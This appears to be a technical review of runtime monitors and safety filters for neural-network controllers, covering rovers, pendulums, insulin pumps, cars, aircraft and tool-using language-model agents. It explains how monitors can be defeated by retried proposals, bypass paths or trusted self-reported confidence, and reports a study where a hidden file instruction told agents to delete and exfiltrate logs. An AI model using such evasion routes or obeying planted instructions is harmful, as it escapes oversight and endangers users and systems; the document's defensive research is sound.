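After a single dangerous command, the original Simplex design kept the untrusted controller off until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control automatically and a way to retrain the network while the fallback controller was running. They tested both in simulation in 2020.

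The first system was a small rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. It also had to stay 0.2 m away from every obstacle, and the researchers allowed another 0.01 m for any part of an obstacle that stuck out between two of the rover's 32 distance sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore had to take over before an obstacle came within 0.41 m. The network regained control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m, which the rover covered in five steps at top speed, prevented rapid switching between the network and the fallback.

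The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of the runs. During those runs, the program kept computing the network's commands and retrained it with a large penalty for each command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. The network then ran without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it gave such a command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining steps, it gave such a command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations that had caused trouble.

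The second system was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the device cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so the fallback switches the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, but after the network was retrained, the fallback did not intervene in any of the remaining 9,600.

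Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the guarantee for the artificial pancreas covers only the lower limit, because the recoverable set does not account for the upper one. Switching off the pump cannot bring down high blood sugar, so the override does nothing to prevent it.

Phan and colleagues also found that an override can interfere with learning. They trained networks to balance a pole, using two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one version, the program replaced every command that would have left the recoverable set with a command from the fallback, and the network learned from the replacement. When tested without the override, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were penalised for such commands completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without giving one. A network that learns only from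 corrected commands apparently gets no signal that its own were bad, and it may come to need the override constantly.

The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the system remains safe during retraining, even if a step makes the network worse. But these experiments mainly tested how often the override was needed. The override's success depended on the simulated physics matching the monitor's model exactly and on the monitor having complete information about the state.

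### A pendulum and a rover in the laboratory

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture into two physical machines. In each, the network and the safety functions ran on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, which behave like independent computers. A small program called a hypervisor keeps them apart, so that a crash or a hacker in the network's half cannot stop the monitor. Only the safe half had access to the motors. This is a practical way to provide the protection on Sha's list.

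The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by swinging the arm. The network had 128 hidden neurons, and the fallback was a simple linear controller. Nesti and colleagues estimated the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the four dimensions of the system's state (two angles and their speeds):

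xᵀPx < 1

Here x is the state, measured from the balanced position, and P is a table of numbers chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The quantity xᵀPx is zero when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control to the network once the value was below 0.1. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought it back.

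The monitor also switched controllers if the network's command was late, so an override can protect against slow answers as well as wrong ones. The pendulum needed a new command every 4 ms, and in 10,000 measurements the longest delay between sending the state to the network and receiving its command was 3.976 ms.

However, the experiment did not satisfy the conditions of the safety proof. The monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they left out the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. The problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated the fallback from many points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the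 physical parameters by 5 percent, and it recovered the pendulum every time. This is good evidence that the pendulum was safe, but it comes from tests, like the evidence for the networks themselves.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover, with a top speed of about 3 m/s, that had to drive through about 20 m of corridor with two turns. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons set its speed and direction. The monitor used a laser scanner, which measures distances directly, rather than the camera. As the rover approached a wall or an obstacle, it entered zones where the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped and needed a person's permission to continue.

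The researchers tried to provoke failures in three ways:

- They drove the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed. The zones slowed it down and it stopped before the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor ordered a stop within the 0.1 s between two laser scans.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands to up to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more, and the monitor repeatedly limited its speed, but it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop.

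Nesti and colleagues chose the sizes of the zones by experiment, without a proof that they were sufficient, because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor and made braking hard to predict. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They justified this partly by assuming that the network could not request more than 1 m/s. But the monitor is meant to work even when the network can't be trusted, and the simulated attack broke that assumption. The rover passed that test, but one successful run does not show that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

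### Checking a learned certificate during operation

For complicated systems, researchers sometimes train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. This function is a certificate that the system is safe only if it has been verified; otherwise, nobody knows where it is wrong, which is the same problem the first network had.

Advance verification means checking the condition on dh/dt throughout the state space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking it only in the region the system is about to enter. If a check needs 100 points along each dimension, covering the whole space for a system with six state variables takes 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while covering a single path takes only about 100.

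At each step, the monitor uses the equations of motion and the limits on the commands to compute every state the system could reach within a set time. If none of these states is unsafe, the system can continue. If some are, the monitor looks for the nearby boundary where the learned function is zero and checks whether the function prevents the system from crossing it. This is fairly easy for ReLU networks because the function is linear within each region where the same neurons are on. If the check fails, the monitor switches to the fallback controller.

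Henzinger and colleagues proved that the warning comes early enough if the monitor looks h + 2ε seconds ahead and finishes each check within ε seconds, where h is the time the fallback needs and ε is the time between observations. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 4.5 s to stop, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 s would have to look 4.7 s ahead.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit. Advance verification took 50 s for a learned function with two layers of eight neurons and 253 s for one with four layers. It had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The run-time checks took less than 16 ms per step on average for all the networks tested, well within the satellite's control interval of 0.1 s.

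Advance verification had shown that a function with 16 layers was faulty. The monitor detected a fault in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 s ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 s ahead. The shorter look-ahead did not necessarily miss a danger in the other runs, because a function that is wrong in some states can still be correct along the satellite's path. The experiment measured warnings and computing time, but did not test whether a fallback could have rescued the satellite. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may not act in time if the system is already close to leaving the protected set.

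## When the network's errors drop out of the guarantee

Hobbs and colleagues write that a verified override keeps the whole system safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". The proof for the braking car supports this, but it assumes that the monitor knows the exact gap and speed and judges only one command at each check. Real monitors work from imperfect measurements, and some newer controllers generate several commands and keep trying until the monitor accepts one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when safety is still independent of the network under these conditions. Their work is mathematical, with no experiments, and uses three notions:

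- A *proposed action* is a command that the network submits to the monitor.
- A command is *viable* in a given state if carrying it out keeps the system in the recoverable set.
- The *certified set* contains all the commands that the monitor would accept at a given check. The system carries out the network's command if it is in this set, and otherwise the fallback acts.

For the car at 20 m/s and 52.5 m from the obstacle, with a check every 0.1 s, any acceleration up to about 1.1 m/s² is viable.

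### How retrying defeats a reliable test

Suppose a monitor tests each command separately, perhaps by running random simulations or by scoring the command with a second network. Suppose also that it wrongly accepts 5 percent of the non-viable commands.

Wan and colleagues give an example in which this test is almost worthless. In physical terms, a robot can choose among many paths, all of them blocked. The monitor has one noisy reading for each path, and the errors in the readings are independent. A blocked path passes only if its reading is too favourable by more than 1.645 standard deviations, which happens 5 percent of the time. The network proposes one path after another, and the robot takes the first that the monitor accepts. The chance that the monitor accepts at least one of n blocked paths is

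1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 0.40 for 10 paths and 0.92 for 50. The test still has an error rate of 5 percent for each path, but the chance of a collision now depends on how many paths the network tries.

Repeated tries can get a bad command past the monitor, even if the network isn't searching for the monitor's flaws. How fast the risk grows depends on how the test's errors are related. If the braking car's monitor measures the gap once and uses that reading to check every proposal, a network that repeats the same command gets the same result each time. If the monitor takes a new noisy reading for each proposal, a bad command will eventually pass. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and their probabilities add up, so ten tries with a 5 percent chance of error each give a risk of 50 percent.

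Some robots already choose among many candidate commands. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for the robot. The model generates up to 32 candidates, a small second network scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. On a real robot arm, choosing among 16 candidates raised the average success rate on four tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a drawer, from 58.3 to 71.9 percent. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar method. Choosing the highest-scoring command improves average performance but doesn't guarantee safety, because it also favours commands that the second network has overrated.

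*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, distinguishes ranking candidates from deciding at run time whether the robot may act. Good average accuracy can be enough for ranking. A run-time checker has to withstand what amounts to a search for its mistakes, so one rare region of wrong scores can make it unusable. Selecting by score also breaks the exchangeability that conformal bounds depend on.

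The same problem arises when a language model generates programs until one passes a set of tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that incorrect programs passing the tests limit how accurate this method can be, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

### Certifying a whole set of commands

The designer can fix this by limiting the chance that the certified set contains *any* non-viable command. For ten paths, the designer could reduce the error rate of each test to 0.5 percent, which makes the total risk at most 5 percent, however the errors are related. But the monitor would then accept a path only if the reading is at least about 2.58 standard deviations on the safe side, so it would reject more paths that are clear.

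An acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the designer cannot divide the risk among separate tests. Instead, the monitor can compute a range for the state and then find the commands that are viable throughout it. Suppose the car is going 20 m/s, its sensor reads 53.5 m, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that the reading is more than 1 m too long. The monitor uses a gap of 52.5 m and certifies every acceleration up to 1.1 m/s².

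If the true gap is at least 52.5 m, every command in the set is viable. If it is only 52.2 m, the set includes commands that are not viable, those with accelerations above about 0.4 m/s². The risk at this check therefore comes only from a reading more than 1 m too long, which has a probability of 0.1 percent no matter how many commands the network tries.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in data analysis. A researcher who tries many combinations of variables and reports the most striking result cannot rely on an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval. In *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) proved that 95 percent intervals are valid however the researcher chooses a result if and only if there is a 95 percent chance that the intervals for all the possible results are correct at once.

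This requires wider intervals. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) attributes the extra width to "simultaneity insurance" and acknowledges that it is generally more than any particular selection method needs. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) reduces the extra width by covering a smaller set of questions, chosen using the data and the selection method. A control engineer could similarly certify only the commands that a particular network is likely to propose, but the guarantee would then depend on the network again.

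### The separation theorem

For a single check, Wan and colleagues proved that

max P(the system carries out a non-viable proposal) = P(the certified set contains a non-viable command)

The maximum is over all possible networks, including one with access to the true state, every measurement error so far and the certified set itself. No real network has all this information, but a guarantee that holds for such a network also holds for one that retries, one that was just retrained and one that an attacker controls.

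The proof has two halves:

- The left side cannot be larger than the right. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, so if it carries out a non-viable one, the set must have contained a non-viable command.
- The left side cannot be smaller either. Consider a network that sees the true state and the certified set. Whenever the set contains a non-viable command, the network proposes it and the system carries it out. Otherwise the network proposes some fixed command, which is either viable or rejected. With this network, the system carries out a non-viable proposal exactly when the set contains one.

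In the car example, the worst-case network has access to the true gap of 52.2 m and proposes an acceleration of 1.1 m/s². A network that kept the car's speed constant in the same situation would do no harm, so the actual risk with an ordinary network may be much lower than the bound.

For a whole run of T checks, the theorem gives

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where a violation means that the system breaks its safety requirement. Each α is an upper limit on the chance that the certified set contains a non-viable command at that check, whatever has happened before. The last term, η, is the residual risk of the design-time certificate. This is the engineers' argument that the system stays safe if it carries out only viable commands and otherwise hands over to the fallback. There may be a small chance, for example, of a gust stronger than the argument allows for.

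To prove this, suppose that the design-time certificate holds and that no certified set during the run contains a non-viable command. At every check, the system then either carries out a viable command or hands over to the fallback while the fallback can still keep it safe, so no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to fail, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. None of these chances depends on the network, so engineers can replace the network, even in the middle of a run, without changing the bound.

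For a single check, a limit on the chance of carrying out a non-viable proposal holds for all networks if and only if the same limit holds for the chance of a bad certified set. For a whole run, the result gives only a sufficient condition for safety, because a non-viable command lacks a proof of safety but may do no harm. For example, a car that accelerates slightly too long may still stop in time if its brakes are better than the engineers assumed. Wan and colleagues therefore do not claim that a system has to certify whole sets of commands to be safe.

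The sum can also be too large to be useful. With ten checks a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 checks. At a risk of 0.1 percent per check, the sum would be 36, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the hourly risk below one in a million would require a risk below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per check, leaving η aside. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that hourly rate through testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure.

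The guarantee depends on the distance sensor's errors but no longer on the network's. This is an improvement if the sensor's errors are easier to bound than those of a large vision network.

### Why a deterministic check adds no risk

Adding up the risks of separate checks is wasteful when errors last. A sensor that reads too long for ten seconds contributes to 100 checks, although it has gone wrong only once. Wan and colleagues therefore give a second version of the bound:

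P(violation) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the monitor's range of possible states at some point during the run. Each ε is the chance that the monitor certifies a command that is not viable for at least one state in that range.

A check that relies on random simulations has an ε above zero. Suppose the monitor simulates each command 100 times and accepts it if none ends in a crash. A command that leads to a crash in 3 percent of simulations passes with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the network submits it ten times and the monitor runs new simulations each time, it has a 39 percent chance of passing at least once.

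A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same inputs. For example, the car's monitor can use the stopping-distance formula to calculate the highest viable acceleration for the shortest possible gap. Engineers prove once, during design, that this calculation certifies only commands that are viable throughout the range. Every ε is then zero, and the bound becomes Γ + η.

To add no statistical risk, the check must be proved correct as well as deterministic. A trained network that scores commands can also be deterministic, but it may consistently accept some bad commands, and a controller that keeps trying commands may find them.

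The remaining statistical risk is in the state estimate and is easy to underestimate. If a monitor tracks 13 independent quantities with a 95 percent interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or 51 percent. To reach 95 percent for all of them together, a standard correction widens each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations either way.

The value of Γ must also hold whichever network controls the car. A hard physical limit on sensor noise meets this condition because it holds whatever the car is doing, but a conformal bound calibrated with one network in control does not meet it by itself. How small Γ can be while the monitor still accepts useful commands depends on what can be learned from the sensors, and Wan and colleagues prove a separate limit on this.

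The original Simplex design is a special case that assumes one proposal per check, exact knowledge of the state and a deterministic switching rule, so only η remains. Safety filters based on barrier functions also define a set of allowed commands, so retrying does not defeat them if the state and the model are correct.

### How the assumptions can fail

Wan and colleagues' *no-bypass* condition requires every command from the network to pass through the monitor. Suppose a software fault lets the network write directly to the motor controller at one check in 1,000. The chance of carrying out a non-viable command is then at least a thousandth of the rate at which the network produces such commands, and nothing limits that rate. Nesti and colleagues protected their pendulum and rover against this by giving only the safe half of the chip access to the motors.

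The monitor must also apply its check regardless of the confidence the network reports. If it accepts every command with a reported confidence above 99 percent, a network that always reports 100 percent is never checked. Wan and colleagues point out that no risk limit below 1 can then hold for every network.

The monitor can safely use information from the network if it only shrinks the certified set. It may brake when the network's confidence is low, but it must still run the physical check even when that confidence is high. Gerald Monroe's suggestion to revert to a safer policy when confidence is low is therefore compatible with the theorem, as long as the physical check remains in place.

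The fallback has to work in every state in which the monitor might trigger it. If a wet road reduces the braking from 5 to 3 m/s every second, a car whose fallback takes over at 52.9 m hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even if the monitor follows its rule.

The limit on η must hold for every network too, including one whose earlier commands have overheated the brakes. If the certificate is valid only when the brakes are cool, either the monitor has to track their temperature or the engineers have to show that no sequence of accepted commands can overheat them.

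The theorem also assumes a single monitor between the network and the actuators. If separate monitors controlled the steering and the brakes, for example, engineers would have to work out the risks again, because what one monitor can infer about the state may depend on what the other does.

### What still depends on the network

The network still determines how well the system performs and how often the fallback takes over. A poor network may keep outputting commands outside the certified set, so the car brakes repeatedly and makes no progress.

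Baheri and Wei (2026) measured this with software agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. A language model is the controller, and a file system replaces the machine. The agent has to obtain confirmation and then change a file on a live system. Harm occurs if it writes or deletes on the live system without confirmation, or if it deletes files elsewhere and then sends data out. The monitor has a few yes-or-no facts about the situation and a list of permitted actions for each combination.

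The researchers compiled this list from 4,000 recorded runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. Their method assumes that any action missing from the records could have its worst possible outcome. For comparison, they computed a certificate that covered only the scripted agent. It gave a risk of zero and forbade nothing, but when an adversarial controller replaced the scripted agent, the controller caused harm every time. The monitor designed for all controllers forbade 4.2 percent of the possible combinations of situation and action, and under it the adversarial controller caused no harm.

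Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind one such monitor, without adjusting it for any of them. One was the scripted agent, and the others were language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, each at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the system's logs and email them out. Without the monitor, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7 percent, depending on the controller. With the monitor, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The average risk was therefore below 0.29 percent, with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/n rule.

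The controllers' success rates still differed greatly. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at the less random setting:

| Controller | Success without monitor | Success with monitor | Blocked proposals per 100 actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 7 billion weights | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 3 billion weights | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |

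The monitor improved the 3-billion-weight model's performance because it let the model try again. The model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the monitor blocked the change, the model asked for confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden change until the monitor ended the run, so it was always safe but never completed the task.

These results depend on assumptions similar to Wan and colleagues'. The file system must respond to an action the same way whichever controller issues it, and the designers must have listed every possible outcome of each action. The monitor's few facts must also include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei found no violations of this last condition in their records, but they note that such a test can refute the condition but not prove it.

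## What the monitor can know about the state

The braking car's monitor compares the gap to the obstacle with 52.9 m, so it needs a value for the gap. Nesti and colleagues' rover measured distances directly with a laser scanner. In many cars and drones, however, a neural network estimates them from camera images, and it may be the same network that the override is meant to guard against. The override then relies on an estimate whose error bound is unknown. This is the most serious objection to the design, because the guarantee may still depend on a network's perception even though it no longer depends on the network's commands.

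Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the estimated gap is never off by more than 3 m. Because the estimate may be 3 m too long, the monitor can take over when it falls to 52.9 + 3 = 55.9 m. If the estimate is 3 m too short, the car then brakes at a true gap of 58.9 m, which is early but not dangerous. If the true speed may be 21 m/s when the measured speed is 20, the takeover distance rises from 52.9 to 57.7 m even with a perfect distance sensor. But wheel sensors measure speed fairly well, so the gap is harder to measure than the speed.

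If nobody knows how large the distance error can get, no takeover distance is known to be large enough. A cautious designer might choose 80 m, which covers errors of up to 27.1 m, but could not show that the network's error never exceeds that. If the network misses the obstacle altogether, its output indicates a clear road, and the fallback does not take over, whatever the takeover distance.

### A limit on every monitor

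Wan and colleagues, who proved the separation theorem, also proved a limit on how well even a clever monitor can work out the true state from poor information. The limit concerns two states that call for different decisions.

For example, take two situations in which the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the monitor checks it every 0.1 s. In the harmless one, the obstacle is 53.5 m away. The car may hold its speed until the next check, because it will then have 51.5 m left and need 50 m to stop. In the dangerous one, the obstacle is 51 m away, and holding the speed leaves 49 m, which is too little. The monitor has to decide whether to allow the command "hold speed" without being told which situation it is in. Three quantities describe how well it can do:

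- The *wrong-admission risk* is the probability that, in the dangerous state, the monitor certifies a command that is not viable.
- The *refusal rate* is the probability that, in the harmless state, it refuses the command that would have been viable.
- The *distinguishability* is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of anything the monitor could observe. It is 0 if both states produce the same information and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

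The theorem is

wrong-admission risk + refusal rate + distinguishability ≥ 1

The proof starts with the harmless state, where the monitor accepts the command with a probability of at least 1 − refusal rate. The monitor's decision depends only on what it observes, so its probability of acceptance differs between the two states by at most the distinguishability. In the dangerous state, it therefore accepts the command with a probability of at least 1 − refusal rate − distinguishability. Each of these acceptances is a wrong admission, because the command is not viable in that state.

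If the distance sensor's noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 m, a single reading gives a distinguishability of about 0.2. A monitor that refuses the command 10 percent of the time in the harmless state must therefore wrongly admit it at least 70 percent of the time in the dangerous state (1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7). To reduce wrong admissions to 1 percent, the monitor would have to refuse the command at least 79 percent of the time in the harmless state.

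Averaging 100 readings with independent errors would cut the noise to 0.5 m and raise the distinguishability to about 0.99. But at ten images a second, this takes ten seconds, during which the car travels 200 m. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that persist from one image to the next, such as those caused by a misaligned camera. When two states produce exactly the same information, the risk and the refusal rate add up to at least 1, however long the monitor collects readings.

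The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so replacing its rules with a better neural network cannot overcome the limit. The monitor would need better information about the state.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

A system with poor sensors can still be safe. The theorem only rules out settling the question at run time with information that does not settle it. Wan and colleagues list three alternatives:

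- Designers can exclude the ambiguous state in advance. If a fence keeps obstacles off a stretch of track, the monitor does not need to look for them there, and the safety argument depends on the fence instead.
- The monitor can allow only commands that are viable in every state it cannot rule out. Suppose fog limits the sensor so that it can exclude obstacles only within 30 m. At 15 m/s the car needs 7.5 m before the brakes take hold and 22.5 m to slow down, so it can drive at a little under that speed without knowing what lies further ahead.
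- If no command is viable in all of those states, the monitor can hand over to the fallback.

The list is complete only for designers who require safety in every state the monitor can't rule out. Other designers may accept a small, stated risk.

The second and third options still require a correct range of possible states. If the range is too wide, the car drives more slowly than it needs to, and if it leaves out the true state, the guarantee no longer holds. A perception network that reports only "no obstacle" makes the range harder to get right, because its output can be the same whether the road is clear or the camera is blinded. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever their operating assumptions fail, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact.

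### What a disturbed image can do to the estimate

Verification programs can prove a bound on part of a perception network's error. In a 2021 study, Wang and colleagues split the error into the network's error on a clean image and the change in its output when something disturbs the image. The programs can bound the second part. One network in the study was meant to output a value near 0 for images of even digits and near 1 for odd ones. When every pixel value could change by up to 0.01, the proved limit on the output's shift was about 0.1 for an average image and 0.29 for the worst of 100. The researchers assumed that the error on clean images was zero, and noted that bounding it is very challenging in general.

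*GUARDIAN* turns this idea into a safety filter that runs during operation. Its main experiment simulates an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s, where it must stay within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from an 8-by-16-pixel camera image, and a simple controller steers towards the centreline. An attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.021 to mislead the network. Without the filter, the attack causes the aircraft to leave the runway.

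The filter repeats these steps every 0.1 s:

1. It takes the image it has received and considers every image within 0.021 of it, one of which must be the undisturbed image.
2. A verification program computes a range that contains every estimate the network could give for those images.
3. The filter widens this range by the network's error bound on clean images. The result contains the true state.
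4. If the controller's steering command is safe for every state in the range and every permitted disturbance, the aircraft carries it out. Otherwise the filter chooses the steering angle with the best worst case.

All of this took 0.032 s per step on an ordinary desktop processor. The aircraft stayed on the runway in all 100,000 trajectories sampled from those consistent with the computed ranges. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the computed range extended past the edge, so the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left the runway. It commanded the sharpest possible right turn. This was enough because right was the safer direction in every state where the aircraft was really in danger, so a full right turn was at least as good for the true state as any smaller correction it needed.

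The experiment shows that a filter can provably protect a system that steers by camera and run at a usable speed. But the proof assumes the clean-image error bound in step 3. The 100,000 trajectories do not test that bound either, because the researchers moved any sampled state that fell outside the computed range back into it. Engineers might well establish the bound by calibration for an image this small and a single runway, but nobody has one for a road camera.

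Overrides are vulnerable to attacks on the sensors. Al-Eryani (2026) proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that corrupted measurements can void a runtime-assurance guarantee.

### Filters that leave room for measurement error

A safety filter can also account for measurement error in the condition it places on the command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They evaluate the barrier function at the estimated state, then subtract the largest amount by which estimation error could have made the situation look safer than it is.

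At 20 m/s and a gap of 60 m, the braking car has h = 10 m to spare, and its filter requires braking at 2.2 m/s² or more. If the estimated gap may be up to 3 m too long, the filter must use h = 7 m and requires at least 2.9 m/s². The car brakes harder, but the guarantee holds for every error of up to 3 m.

Such a condition may have no solution. Suppose the car has used up its spare distance, so that the true h is zero, and the estimate becomes 3 m too short. The filter starts from −3 m, subtracts another 3 m, and requires braking at 5.8 m/s², more than the brakes can provide. Full braking would keep the car safe, but this cannot be shown from the formula. This happens more often as the possible error grows.

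Dean and colleagues' method requires a known set that contains the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) offers a filter that engineers can build without knowing the error's size. However, *GUARDIAN* explains that when errors are large, the filter guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. For the car, the enlarged set might include positions 2 m past the front of the obstacle. Engineers would need to know the error's size to work out how far the set extends.

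Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared these approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly round an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They ran 1,000 flights for each filter and noise level:

| Filter | Unsafe flights, noise 0.1 | Unsafe flights, noise 0.3 | Computing time per step |
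|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard, ignores the error | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed allowance, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed allowance, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive allowance | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| One command safe in all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| New filter with worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| New filter with learned allowance | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

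The fixed allowances are two settings of Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter. Almost any filter was good enough at the lower noise level, but the filters that adjusted a single estimate began to fail at the higher level.

Requiring one command to be safe in all possible states prevented collisions, but the filter may be slow to steer either way when the obstacle is straight ahead. If the drone may be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre, steering left is best in some possible states and steering right in others. The same problem limits the method in *GUARDIAN*, which assumes that one direction is safe throughout the range of possible states. In a simpler two-dimensional version of the test, where that assumption fails, the method led to collisions and to many runs that never reached the goal.

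Rober and colleagues' worst-case filter avoids the hesitation by using the worst possible state to calculate how the safety margin would change without a command, but only the estimated state to calculate what the command adds. The command may therefore work less well in the true state than calculated. A second calculation finds the largest possible shortfall, and if the remaining margin is larger, the safety condition holds for the true state. The learned version replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

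The researchers also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot crossing a room with two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 percent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the learned one. Ten trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The filter can tolerate large errors, but it needs a bound on their size, which the researchers set to cover the drift they had measured in earlier runs.

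### Perception bounds that vary with the state

Conformal prediction can supply an error bound when none can be proved, but a single bound for all conditions has to be wide enough for the worst of them. Perception errors often depend on the state. For example, images blur at high speed, and laser reflections cause scanner errors at certain angles. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* therefore divides the possible states into regions and calibrates a separate bound for each. The bounds all hold throughout a run with a chosen probability, and a reachability program uses them to compute where the system could go.

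One test used a one-tenth-scale model of a racing car, which had to take a corner between walls. A network and a statistical filter estimated the car's position and heading from a laser scan with 21 readings, and most of the errors occurred near the corner. The researchers collected 4,000 runs of 50 steps each, at ten steps a second, and wanted bounds that would hold throughout 95 percent of runs. With bounds that varied by position across nine regions, the bounds held in 97.5 percent of the 2,000 runs set aside for testing. The program proved that whenever these bounds hold, the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls. An earlier method, whose bounds varied with time instead, gave a minimum distance of 19.99 cm at best.

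This guarantee applies to a system that uses a neural network for perception, and it doesn't require a model of how the scanner's readings arise. But it covers five seconds of driving and allows the bounds to fail in one run out of 20. The calculation took almost nine days, so it has to be done before the car sets off. The guarantee also assumes that later runs start from the same distribution of positions and use the same controller, so the bounds would need recalibrating for a different controller.

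### Bounding only the dangerous errors

Many perception errors do no harm, so engineers needn't bound all of them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes starting from the accidents that a perception error could cause. For each accident, engineers describe the driving situation and the pattern of errors that would lead to a crash in it. For instance, a car waiting to turn left may pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle if it misses that vehicle in several successive images, while missing a distant vehicle may not matter. Engineers then estimate how often the situation occurs, how often the error pattern occurs in it and how often a crash follows, and combine the three estimates into a limit on the crash rate.

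By the same reasoning, a detector with no useful bound on its error in a single image can still have one over a sequence of images. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and sometimes misses the stationary obstacle, but never in more than five images in a row. The monitor then goes at most 0.6 s without a valid reading. If the distance readings are otherwise exact, repeating the takeover calculation with 0.6 s between checks gives 67.9 m instead of 52.9 m.

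Salay and colleagues' argument still needs evidence that five misses in a row is the limit and that the list of dangerous patterns is complete. The limit is difficult to show because errors in successive images tend to occur together.

### A simpler sensor for the monitor

The most direct solution is to give the monitor a sensor that does not need a neural network, such as radar. A radar measures distance from the time a radio signal takes to return, and its makers can specify and test its accuracy. If the radar reliably detects the obstacle and never overestimates the distance by more than 0.5 m, the monitor can take over at 53.4 m, whatever the camera network outputs.

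The monitor can still use the camera by acting on the shorter of the two distances. A false camera reading may then cause unnecessary braking, but it cannot delay braking that the radar reading requires. In terms of Wan and colleagues' theorem, the second sensor makes the dangerous and harmless states easier to distinguish, provided the sensors don't fail together.

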